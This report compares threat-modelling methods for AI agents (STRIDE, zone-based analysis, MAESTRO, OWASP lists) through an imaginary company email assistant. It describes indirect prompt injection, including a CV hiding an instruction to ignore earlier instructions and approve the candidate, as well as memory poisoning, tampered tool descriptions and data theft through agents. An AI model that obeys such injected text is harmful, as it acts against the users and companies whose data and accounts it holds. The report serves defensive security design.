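# Threat modelling for AI agents: zone-based methods compared with STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP guidance

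## Background: AI agents and how threats to a system are modelled

Threat modelling is the study of a system's design to work out what could go wrong, how it could happen, and what would stop it. Engineers at Microsoft, including Adam Shostack, did much of the formative work between roughly 1999 and 2012, as Shostack recounts in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). In STRIDE, the best-known method from that period, analysts break a system into parts and check each part against six kinds of threat. In an AI agent, a newer kind of system, a language model chooses the program's next action, and text from a stranger can change that choice.

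In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. It is less clear how much they need adapting. STRIDE, used well, may already find the attacks that matter, or architects may need another way to divide up the system, such as zones with different levels of trust.

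### The agent loop

In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools.

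The model only produces text. When that text contains a request for an action, the surrounding software (often called the harness) carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost. In his conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Christian Schneider summarises this cycle as think, act, observe, repeat. He contrasts it with the ordinary one-shot call, where a program sends the model one prompt and gets one reply. The planner is the part of the agent that interprets the goal and picks the next action, and it consists of a language model running in this loop.

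Suppose an employee asks whether a supplier has replied about an invoice, and whether the amount matches the contract. The planner requests a mail search, which returns the supplier's reply as text. The planner then requests a search of the company's documents, gets the contract clause, compares the two figures and answers. No programmer set the order of these steps. If the supplier had written that the figures were in an attachment, the planner would probably have opened the attachment next. So even when nobody is acting maliciously, text from outside the company influences what the agent does, and an agent that ignored this text would be of little use.

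A tool is any outside function the planner can call, such as one that sends email. Many agents discover and call tools on separate servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, the maker of a ticket system can run an MCP server that advertises a tool for opening tickets, with a short description of what the tool does and which inputs it needs. The model uses that description to choose which tool to call, so whoever runs the server writes part of the model's input. The server's code can also change after a company has connected to it. The publisher of an MCP package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

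Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents that it never saw in training. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) divides RAG into indexing, retrieval and generation. In a common design, software first converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores it. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a vector too and retrieves the documents whose vectors are closest. It adds these documents to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. For example, a question about parental leave would retrieve the relevant page of a staff handbook. The software does not consider who wrote a document unless someone builds in a check.

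An agent's memory is whatever it stores and later reads back into its input. Willison notes that the loop already has short-term memory, because earlier steps stay in the conversation, and that an extra set of tools is the most promising way to add long-term memory. For example, an assistant might save a note that an employee wants summaries in German and read it again the following week. Some systems share memory between users. In Schneider's example, a summary that one user wrote on Tuesday becomes context for another user on Friday.

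### Indirect prompt injection

Mail, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and saved notes all end up in the planner's input, and any of them may contain instructions. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads, rather than typed by its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruiting example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A firm uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate puts a hidden instruction in his CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve him. He needs no access to the system beyond submitting the CV. When an injection makes an agent take harmful actions, NIST calls this agent hijacking.

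The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why the problem is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value to the database separately so that it never treats the value as a command. A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and all the fetched text into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence.

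Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to give that text less weight, which helps. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the training works usually but not always. David C describes these measures as an attempt to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it, and he thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection. Even perfect labels would not settle which instructions the agent should follow, because an employee may tell it to "do what Anna asks in her mail", and it should then follow instructions it finds in the data.

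The results from 2026 support his view so far. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models in tool use, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 behaviours tested.

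An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a stranger who emails a company probably learns less from each failure than a contestant does, so this figure is only a rough guide. The models are also no longer the newest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records further rounds of a recurring injection contest up to August 2026, as well as a bug bounty on agents in production use.

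Filters that look for known phrases work poorly because an attacker can always reword, as David C notes. Training agents on more attacks may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which it made them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of repeats of one attack. Human attackers got past all twelve proposed defences in tests by Nasr and colleagues, cited in *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored SC Media article from August 2026.

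Designs that put a barrier outside the model look more promising. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the model proposes an action and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to run it. SC Media's article claims that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or similar designs when it was written. The article is sponsored, so it is not the best source for a claim about the whole market, but the other accounts don't contradict it.

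It is harder to establish how often criminals use injection. The same article calls the threat "still mostly theory", meaning that researchers staged the best-known cases, but it also cites a Google study that found malicious attempts in public web pages rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's report on a 2026 review by OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) describes published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk. The two accounts are compatible, since a vulnerability can be published whether or not anyone has exploited it.

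David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text can do as much damage as one with direct access to the agent's tools. Someone then has to work out what that damage could be in the particular system.

### Four questions and a diagram

Shostack organises that work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

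Shostack chose "working on" rather than "building" so that a team would analyse only the part it is changing now, not everything that already exists. The third question leaves out the word "fix" because a team may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else, or remove the feature that causes it. The fourth asks whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens it to a "good enough job", which suits beginners, although Shostack objects that "good enough" is hard to assess. Both versions are hard to answer. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues still found no agreed benchmark in 2025.

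Threat modellers usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, though Shostack accepts other kinds of drawing. In the current convention, set out in *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a rectangle is an outside party (a person or code beyond the team's control), a rounded rectangle is a process, two parallel lines are a data store, and arrows are the flows between them. Data-flow diagrams date from the 1970s, and older ones show a process as a circle. Threat modellers later added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, now drawn as a dashed closed shape around the parts that belong together.

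Hernan and colleagues use an invented company to show how a diagram can go wrong. Its sales staff send accounting files to a server, which analyses them and stores the results in a database. In the first diagram, nobody reads that database. The diagram should include a reader, even though the customer never mentioned one and a designer might consider it out of scope, because someone could steal or falsify the data on its way to the reader. One of their rules is therefore that every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Another is that there must be a process between a person and a disk, because data never moves by itself from one to the other. Their corrected diagram also shows the sales staff's laptops simply as outside parties, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send the server anything, regardless of what the official program would have sent.

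A trust boundary marks a line where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted differently, and the receiving side should assume nothing about what arrives. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries "perhaps the most subjective" of the diagram symbols. They suggest examining exposed flows first and spending less effort on flows that lie wholly inside a boundary. In theory, those inner flows could be skipped because everything there is trusted, but in practice anything can fail.

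### A company assistant

This report uses one imaginary system as an example throughout. A company gives its staff an assistant that reads the user's email, searches company documents, keeps notes between sessions, and can send email and open tickets. The assistant is a single agent and does not communicate with other agents.

| Component | Symbol | What flows in and out | Whose words it can carry |
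|---|---|---|---|
| User | Outside party | Requests to the planner; answers back | The employee's |
| Outside correspondents | Outside party | Mail to and from the company | Anyone's |
| Mailbox | Data store | Incoming mail; messages to the planner on request | Staff's and any sender's |
| Company documents and their index | Data store | Files from staff; matching passages to the planner (RAG) | Staff's, and those of anyone whose files they import |
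| Planner | Process | Requests, mail, passages, notes and tool results in; answers and tool calls out | All of these |
| Notes (memory) | Data store | Text from the planner in one session; the same text back in a later one | The planner's, which may repeat anyone's |
| Mail-sending tool | Process | Recipient and text from the planner; mail to any address | The planner's |
| Ticket tool, on a separate MCP server | Process | Its description and results to the planner; ticket text from the planner | The server operator's and the planner's |

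The flow from an agent's mailbox to its planner can carry a stranger's text to the part of the system that decides what to do. An architect who thinks in terms of networks might draw one trust boundary around everything that runs on the company's own machines: the mailbox, documents, planner, notes and mail-sending tool. This flow would then lie inside the boundary, among the flows that deserve less effort. If the architect instead draws the boundary according to who wrote the text, the flow becomes one of the most exposed in the diagram.

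The assistant also has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, because a single injected text can be enough for an attacker to steal data through such an agent. Removing one of the three lowers the risk but does not eliminate it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, on research in which attacks worked with only two of the three present.

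There are four common ways to analyse a system like this one for threats. With STRIDE, the architect checks each element of the system diagram for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. With a zone method, the architect groups components and channels by how far they should be trusted and examines every crossing between groups. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) uses five zones, for input, planning, tools, memory and communication between agents. MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts components into seven layers of the technology stack, which show where a component sits but not how far to trust it. With OWASP's threat lists, the architect starts from named threats, such as the hijacking of an agent's goal, and looks for places in the system where each could occur.

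## How STRIDE works and what it finds in an agent

STRIDE began as an internal memo at Microsoft. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed six categories of threat for product teams to look for at the design stage, and the initials of the categories give the method its name. They had Windows NT, Office and web browsers in mind. The memo ran in an in-house journal and was not public for more than a decade, as Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE*. Microsoft adopted the method in 2002, according to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Students still learn it, for example from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's course chapter *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025).

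### The six categories

Each category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. The pairs and definitions below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the examples come from the company assistant.

| Category | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating a person or a system | An outsider logs in with an employee's stolen password |
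| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An outsider alters a file in the document store |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | An employee denies asking for a mail to go out, and no log can settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | A search shows an employee part of a salary file that she cannot open |
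| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Thousands of long mails use up the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A stranger's mail causes the assistant to send a message in the employee's name |

STRIDE's categories overlap. Hernan and colleagues consider an attacker who deletes a salesperson's machine from the list of machines allowed to report sales. This could count as tampering with the list or as denial of service to the salesperson. They call it tampering and advise readers not to worry too much about the terminology.

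The label does matter when the analyst picks a control, because each category has standard defences. If an analyst files indirect prompt injection under tampering, the usual defences are integrity checks such as digital signatures, which the malicious mail would pass because it arrives exactly as its sender wrote it. An analyst who files the same attack under elevation of privilege will ask the more useful question of whether this sender should be able to make the assistant send mail at all. In a similar case, which Kohnfelder and Garg give as an example of elevation of privilege, a server performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user because it fails to first take on that user's identity and limits.

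Kohnfelder and Garg also list threats that software alone cannot fully address. One is privilege misuse, for example when an administrator with full rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. An agent that reads strangers' mail with an employee's permissions creates much the same risk, but does so routinely.

### Per element and per interaction

Early threat modelling sessions at Microsoft relied on brainstorming. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, recalls that even experts' sessions had problems with completeness and repeatability. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard then analysed records of past vulnerabilities, in work they did not publish, and the company built a fixed procedure on the result. Threats cluster, so each type of diagram element tends to suffer from only some of the six. In the procedure, known as STRIDE per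 element, the analyst visits every element and checks the categories for its type:

| Diagram element | Categories to check |
|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Process | All six |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

If a data store holds logs, the analyst also checks it for repudiation, because an attacker who deletes the logs can deny what he did. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* (2007) points out that logs are almost always the defence against repudiation.

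The company assistant has two outside parties, three data stores, three processes and about twelve flows, which makes nearly 70 checks. For each check, the analyst decides whether the threat applies and, if it does, picks a control. For information disclosure, Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) suggests access control policies or encryption. Its author built threat models with customers for about nine months and found insecure design in every engagement. These findings are a good reason to do threat modelling, but they don't show what the models missed.

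The table reflects the kinds of issue for which Microsoft ships updates, and Shostack suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it. An agent is a good reason to extend it. The table does not list elevation of privilege as a threat to data stores, presumably because stored data does not normally act on its own. In the company assistant, however, a message in the mailbox can lead the planner to act. An analyst who follows the table strictly will miss this threat at the mailbox and has to find it at the planner, where all six categories apply.

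The procedure also assumes that the threats to an element stay the same as long as the diagram is accurate and the design does not change, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* explains. That assumption is less reliable for the ticket tool, because its operator can make a change that puts the diagram out of date without anyone at the company changing the assistant.

The second variant, STRIDE per interaction, examines each data flow together with its source and destination, as Sion, Wuyts and colleagues describe it. For the assistant, one such interaction is "the mailbox passes a message to the planner". The analyst asks what could go wrong in that exchange, and so considers the stranger's text together with the process that acts on it. This seems a better fit for agents, but it needs a larger reference table, and Shostack's book on threat modelling recommends STRIDE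 per element for beginners.

Experiments have not shown that the wider view helps. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, had 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system in teams. On average, the per-element teams found 62% of the threats on the researchers' reference lists and the per-interaction teams found 49%, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, about 60% of the reported threats were correct.

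Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students in smaller teams. The per-interaction teams did slightly better, with 3.6 correct threats per hour against 2.5, and 43% of their reported threats correct against 40%. Neither difference was significant, but a further test did not establish that the two variants perform equally well. The researchers marked a threat as wrong if the team had left out its description, so the low percentages partly reflect incomplete reports. They did not measure how many threats the teams missed.

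In both experiments the students found repudiation and elevation of privilege least often. In the replication, teams identified about two of each. Those categories matter a lot for an agent, because elevation of privilege is the best fit for prompt injection and repudiation covers working out afterwards who caused an action. But none of the students in the replication analysed an agent, and most were new to threat modelling, so professionals may do better.

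### A pass over the company assistant

The table below shows an illustrative pass over the assistant, limited to the threats that a careful analyst would probably rank highest.

| Component | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| User | Spoofing: someone with a stolen password gives the assistant orders as the employee | Login with a second factor; a fresh login before sensitive actions |
| User | Repudiation: an employee denies having requested an action | A log that ties each request to a verified user and to the tool calls that followed |
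| Outside correspondents | Spoofing: a stranger forges a supplier's address | Checks that the sender's domain authorised the message |
| Mailbox | Information disclosure: the assistant's credential opens every mailbox in the company | A read-only credential for the current user's mailbox |
| Company documents and index | Information disclosure: a search returns passages from files that the user may not open | The file's access rules, applied again at each search |
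| Company documents and index | Tampering: someone plants a false or malicious document | Limits on who may import files; a record of each file's origin |
| Planner | Elevation of privilege: a stranger's text leads the planner to use tools that the stranger has no right to use | Permission checks outside the model; the user's approval before mail goes to a new address |
| Planner | Repudiation: nobody can tell whether the user or a stranger's mail prompted an action | A log of the planner's input, the source of each passage, and every tool call |
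| Planner | Denial of service: a flood of mail or an endless series of tool calls uses up the budget | Limits on message size, steps and cost |
| Notes | Tampering: a stranger's text ends up in a note and influences later sessions | A source label on each note; the user's approval before the assistant saves outside text |
| Notes | Information disclosure: one employee's notes appear in another's session | A separate store for each user |
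| Mail-sending tool | Information disclosure: confidential text leaves the company | A list of permitted recipients; the user's approval for all others |
| Mail-sending tool | Denial of service: the assistant sends so much mail that other companies block its address | A limit on messages per hour |
| Ticket tool | Spoofing: another server poses as the ticket server | Verification of the server's identity on every connection |
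| Ticket tool | Tampering: the operator changes the tool after the company has approved it | A fixed version where possible; a new review whenever the description changes |

Many of these rows could come from a threat model of any business application, which is useful because an agent is also ordinary software. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, points out that systems built on language models inherit the threats of common applications. It mentions a case in which problems with an open-source component made ChatGPT leak users' names, email addresses and payment addresses without anyone needing to trick the model.

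STRIDE is good at finding risks from stolen credentials and over-broad permissions. Checking the user for spoofing leads the analyst to the login. Checking the mailbox for disclosure shows whether the developers gave the assistant one credential for the whole company, which is easier to set up than one for each user. Kohnfelder and Garg described the same mistake in 1999, in servers that gave a client access to anything the server itself could reach.

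STRIDE also shows that the assistant needs a log. The original diagram has none, and nobody can address the repudiation threats without one. The analyst therefore has to add the log as a data store and check it for threats too. It will hold copies of private mail, which makes it a target for theft, and the planner should not be able to alter it.

Flooding is an old problem, but with an agent it also runs up the company's bill, because one incoming message can set off a series of paid model and tool calls. Limiting the number of messages may not be enough if a single long message can keep the loop running, so the table also includes limits on steps and cost.

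Indirect prompt injection belongs in the planner's elevation-of-privilege row, but only an analyst who already knows that a language model may follow instructions in an email will enter it there. STRIDE provides the category and a place to look, but knowledge of the technology has to come from elsewhere. Hernan and colleagues accept that this is true of older technology too. Well into their worked example, they note that their discussion has missed a simple attack, in which a salesperson submits the same valid sales data twice. They found it by using a prepared list of questions about known attacks. Shostack's *Threat Trees* (2014) are lists of this kind, organised by element and category, and he leaves out follow-on damage to keep them manageable. A comparable list for agents would include the question "whose text can reach this process?"

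Critics say that a STRIDE analysis misses multi-step attacks, although Kohnfelder and Garg had already described attacks in which one minor break-in leads to another.

### An audit of local agent code

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to decide what to look for in the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, read files, control the browser and use stored passwords. They examined its runtime, the code that assembles the model's input, reads the model's output and carries out its tool calls.

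They drew a data-flow diagram and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to tools and add-ons, and where it connects to the network. At each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between the two. They used the answers to derive five classes of weakness, each with its own numbered boundary.

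| Boundary | STRIDE category | What crosses | What the code should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Tampering | Untrusted text on its way into the prompt or memory | Is the text safe to place among trusted instructions? |
| B2 | Tampering | A value from the model or user on its way to execution | Is the value safe to execute? |
| B3 | Elevation of privilege | A file path or a sandbox setting | Does the action stay within its limits? |
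| B4 | Information disclosure | A web address, log line or error message | Is it safe to send out? |
| B5 | Spoofing | A caller's identity | May this caller use this function? |

Tampering appears at both B1 and B2 because the fixes differ. In one of the OpenClaw flaws, the runtime copied the name of a working folder into the model's standing instructions, and a folder name can contain hidden characters that disrupt those instructions. Code at B1 can strip out such characters, but a dangerous command that the model writes later needs a check at B2. Cleaning the text also can't reliably remove an instruction written in plain words, so treating injection as tampering again leads to a control that covers only part of the problem.

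The researchers excluded two of STRIDE's six categories, denial of service and repudiation. They excluded denial of service because resource exhaustion is usually visible only while an agent is running, but they kept flaws that are visible in the code, such as a missing size limit. They excluded repudiation because it concerns the integrity of audit logs rather than the coding flaws they were looking for. This makes sense for an audit of source code, but a company that adopted the five classes as its threat model would lose the checks for missing logs and most of those for flooding.

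To test the approach, Zhang and colleagues collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published from late January to mid-May 2026. They could use 446 of them, which is hard to reconcile with an appendix that reports a link to the corrected code for only 365 of the 602. They studied the 229 usable advisories from before April and wrote detection rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code for known kinds of flaw. They then ran the rules once on the 217 later advisories.

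Semgrep detected 21.7% of the later flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new rules added. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous because a detection counted if the program flagged anything, even something unrelated, in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. On a current version of OpenClaw, each program raised more than 3,400 alarms. A single reviewer checked 25 from each program and judged three of each 25 (12%) to be correct.

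The results show that agent code has recurring flaws that general-purpose rules miss. They are weaker evidence for STRIDE itself, because the researchers derived the rules from 229 past advisories and used STRIDE for the headings. The researchers did not test whether other headings would have worked as well.

The flaws were mostly familiar. The largest group was 77 flaws that let an attacker bypass an authorisation check, followed by 31 that exposed files outside the permitted folder through a crafted file path and 30 that let an attacker run commands. This fits the view that STRIDE's ordinary checks still matter for agents. It doesn't show that prompt injection is rare, because when a model obeys a malicious email, there may be no faulty code for developers to fix and so no advisory to publish.

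The rules did worst on flaws that depend on what the developers intended. Of the 16 cases where a list of forbidden items was incomplete, Semgrep detected six and CodeQL eight. An incomplete list looks correct to anyone who does not know what should be on it. Zhang and colleagues studied only one agent and only reported flaws, and they expect the five classes to need extending for systems with several agents or long-term memory.

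Every part of OpenClaw's runtime has the same privileges as the person who started it. Shostack (2008) defines a trust boundary as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. Under a strict reading of that definition, there would be no boundary inside the runtime. Zhang and colleagues still put boundaries B1 and B2 there, because they looked for the points where an attacker's data turns into a privileged action.

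## What a zone is, and the five zones of an agent

Zones were used in factories and power grids before they were used in AI agents. Under IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, operators divide a plant into zones and conduits. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, describe a zone as a set of assets with the same security requirements. A conduit links one zone to another, or to an outside network, and controls what passes between them.

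An electricity company might put its corporate office in one zone and a substation's control room in another. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains that zones can be physical or logical, and that a conduit between them can be a cable or an encrypted tunnel. Operators put the strongest controls on the conduits, so an attacker who breaks into an office computer cannot easily reach the control room.

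Each zone also has a target security level. A zone at level 1 should withstand accidents and casual misuse, and a zone at level 4 should withstand attackers with the resources of a state. Medam and Quinelato point out that an engineer cannot work out from the target which rule to install, and that there is little guidance on building conduits.

Medam and Quinelato also show how a control on a conduit can be too coarse. In their main example, a car manufacturer gives its suppliers remote access to a plant. An identity check controls whether a supplier's session may enter, but it cannot distinguish a command that reads a value from one that changes it. Some older controllers also execute commands from any sender. They therefore add a second rule based on the command itself.

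An agent's planner resembles those older controllers because it cannot reliably identify who an instruction came from, so protection has to be placed on the paths into and out of it. This protection works better on outputs than on inputs. A tool call has a fixed format, like an industrial command, so a program can detect an attempt to send mail to a new address. An incoming email has no field that marks one of its sentences as a command.

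### Zones in STRIDE diagrams

Architects who use STRIDE already draw zones but usually name only the borders between them. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* recommends dotted lines in the diagram "to distinguish domains".

*Rapid threat model prototyping* (Mallory, 2021) describes a variant of the same name that gives every element a zone number. Zone 0 holds whatever the team does not control, such as outside users. Zone 1 holds elements that deal directly with Zone 0, such as a web server, and higher numbers mark more critical elements with tighter controls. A data flow takes the number of the system that started it. This rule would be misleading in the company assistant. The planner starts the mail search, so the returned text would get the planner's high number even though a stranger wrote it.

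A healthcare study shows what zones do in a full STRIDE analysis. In 2025, Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, modelled an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. It can consult health records, a translator and a medical knowledge base. Their data-flow diagram has 33 flows and eight boundaries:

| Boundary | What is inside | Trust assumption |
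|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or doctor | The web application does not trust their input |
| Healthcare platform | The platform and its patient database | The parts trust each other |
| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Untrusted |
| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, store of intermediate data | The parts trust each other |
| LLM interaction | The language model | Data that crosses is untrusted |
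| External communication | Outside repository that supplies new model versions | Untrusted |
| Model management | Deployment process, store of models | The parts trust each other |
| Data logging | Monitoring process, store of logs | The parts trust each other |

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) reuse these boundaries in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They treat every flow across a boundary as a potential attack path and assume that flows within a boundary are secure "due to mutual trust".

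This assumption saves a lot of work and is often reasonable in ordinary software. A program can check that a value is a date before accepting it, and it will still be a date when another component reads it. Text meant for a language model is different. A filter at the border may catch some injections, but an instruction that gets past it is as dangerous inside as it was outside, and the system may store that instruction and read it many times.

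In the healthcare design, the task executor can fetch a passage from the knowledge base and store it, and the task planner can later use it in a prompt. Neither the storing nor the later reading crosses a boundary. But the language model has its own boundary, so the analyst has to examine the text again when the prompt reaches the model.

The company assistant loses even that second check if the architect draws a single boundary around the company's machines. The analyst would then examine a stranger's mail when it arrives and any outgoing message, but not the steps in between, where the planner reads the mail and turns it into a tool call.

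Nagaraja and Bahsi do not follow their own assumption strictly, because their attack trees include planting false data in the orchestrator's memory, which happens inside a boundary. But they say that attackers often need internal access for such attacks, and they rate the likelihood of attacks on the orchestrator at 2 to 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for prompt injection. Their follow-up paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), states that an attacker cannot poison shared memory without first compromising the orchestration workflow.

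This is too optimistic for the company assistant, because a stranger can send an email and the planner may copy part of it into a note during its normal work. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) treats this as the central threat. Untrusted text enters memory and can influence the agent's plans in a later session, even when the system's own policies sit in a separate, protected channel.

### The five zones

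Schneider's zones follow the agent's work. In his blog post, he says the zones describe where attacks enter and how they spread, and are not a new taxonomy of threats. In his talk, he also gives each zone a level of trust.

| Zone | Contents | Level of trust | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | Every channel that brings data into the agent's context: user prompts, emails, retrieved documents, responses from outside services, tool descriptions | None; any channel may be hostile | The employee's requests, mail, document passages, the ticket tool's description and results |
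| 2. Planning and reasoning | Interpreting the goal, dividing it into tasks, choosing tools | None for instructions found in the context | The planner |
| 3. Tool execution | Database queries, calls to other services, file operations, running code | Limited to the current task; each call uses a privilege on the user's behalf | Mail search, document search, sending mail, opening tickets |
| 4. Memory and state | The current conversation, intermediate results, long-term storage | Uncertain; earlier sessions or other users may have written it | The conversation so far and the notes |
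| 5. Inter-agent communication | Messages between cooperating agents | That of the worst input the other agent has received | Empty, because there is only one agent |

An attack often passes through several zones. A hidden instruction in an email enters through Zone 1, changes the plan in Zone 2 and causes a tool call in Zone 3. If the planner saves the instruction in a note in Zone 4, it can affect the agent again later.

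The trust levels are useful warnings, but they don't form a scale. "None" is a level, "limited to the current task" is a rule about permissions, and "uncertain" means that someone has to find out. The level for Zone 5 depends on another agent's inputs. An engineer can compare a level 2 zone in a power grid with a level 4 zone, but cannot say whether an agent's Zone 3 deserves more trust than its Zone 4.

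The entry for Zone 2 describes the text in the planner's context, not the planner's permissions. The planner may have every permission the employee has. It is dangerous because it combines those permissions with untrusted text.

### Zones, layers, network segments and privilege levels

A layer shows where a component sits in the technology stack. The Purdue model similarly sorts power grid equipment by function, from circuit breakers and sensors at level 0 to billing software at levels 4 and 5. Operators have used these levels as a starting point for zones. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues explain that levels and zones no longer match well because some companies now coordinate large numbers of small batteries and solar panels over the internet, on paths that span several levels and bypass the traditional network boundaries. An operator can still analyse such a company with zones and conduits,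 because a zone depends on security requirements and does not need a fixed place in the hierarchy.

The same applies to an agent. The assistant's mailbox and document index are both data stores, so a layered model such as MAESTRO would probably put them in the same layer. A zone analysis should separate them if anyone can write to the mailbox but only staff can add documents to the index.

Devices such as firewalls divide a network into segments. The mailbox, the notes and the planner may all be on one segment, in which case a firewall would treat a stranger's mail moving from the mailbox to the planner as ordinary internal traffic. The ticket server is on another company's network, but moving it to the local segment would not make its description safer if the same operator still wrote it.

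A privilege level limits what a component may do, but how far a text can be trusted depends on who could have written it. The planner can have high privileges and still read a message from someone with none. Mallory's zone numbers make this difference harder to see, because a high number marks an element as critical but does not show where its input came from.

Tufts University lists typical places for a trust boundary, including between a private network and the public internet, between processes, between virtual machines, and between a program's memory and the operating system's. Hardware, an operating system or network equipment can enforce these boundaries. Nothing comparable separates a stranger's sentence from the employee's once both are in the model's input. An architect can still draw a boundary between them in a diagram, but no component would enforce it.

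### Tool descriptions, retrievers and the planner

Some parts of an agent, such as tool descriptions, are hard to place. The planner reads the ticket tool's description before it calls the tool, so a hidden instruction there can change the plan, even though the tool itself seems to fit in Zone 3. In his talk, Schneider therefore puts tool descriptions in Zone 1 and records a hidden instruction in one as a crossing from Zone 1 to Zone 2. In his blog post, he places the same step in Zone 2 alone.

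The zone label affects which defence an analyst considers. An analyst looking at Zone 1 will probably want to review the description and store a fingerprint of the approved version, so that any change triggers a new review. An analyst looking at Zone 2 is more likely to ask what the planner could do after reading a bad description. Recording the crossing between the zones helps analysts consider both defences.

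The tool's code does belong in Zone 3. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), an analysis of open agent systems, notes that a tool may do more than its interface shows. Schneider similarly points out that a tool's fingerprint stays the same if the operator changes the code but not the description. The ticket tool therefore needs at least two entries, one for the text it gives the planner and one for the actions it carries out.

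*From Storage to Steering* similarly treats tool implementations as trusted and the text in tool outputs as untrusted. Trusting the implementation is sensible for tools that the company's own developers wrote, but much less safe for the ticket tool, whose code another organisation can change.

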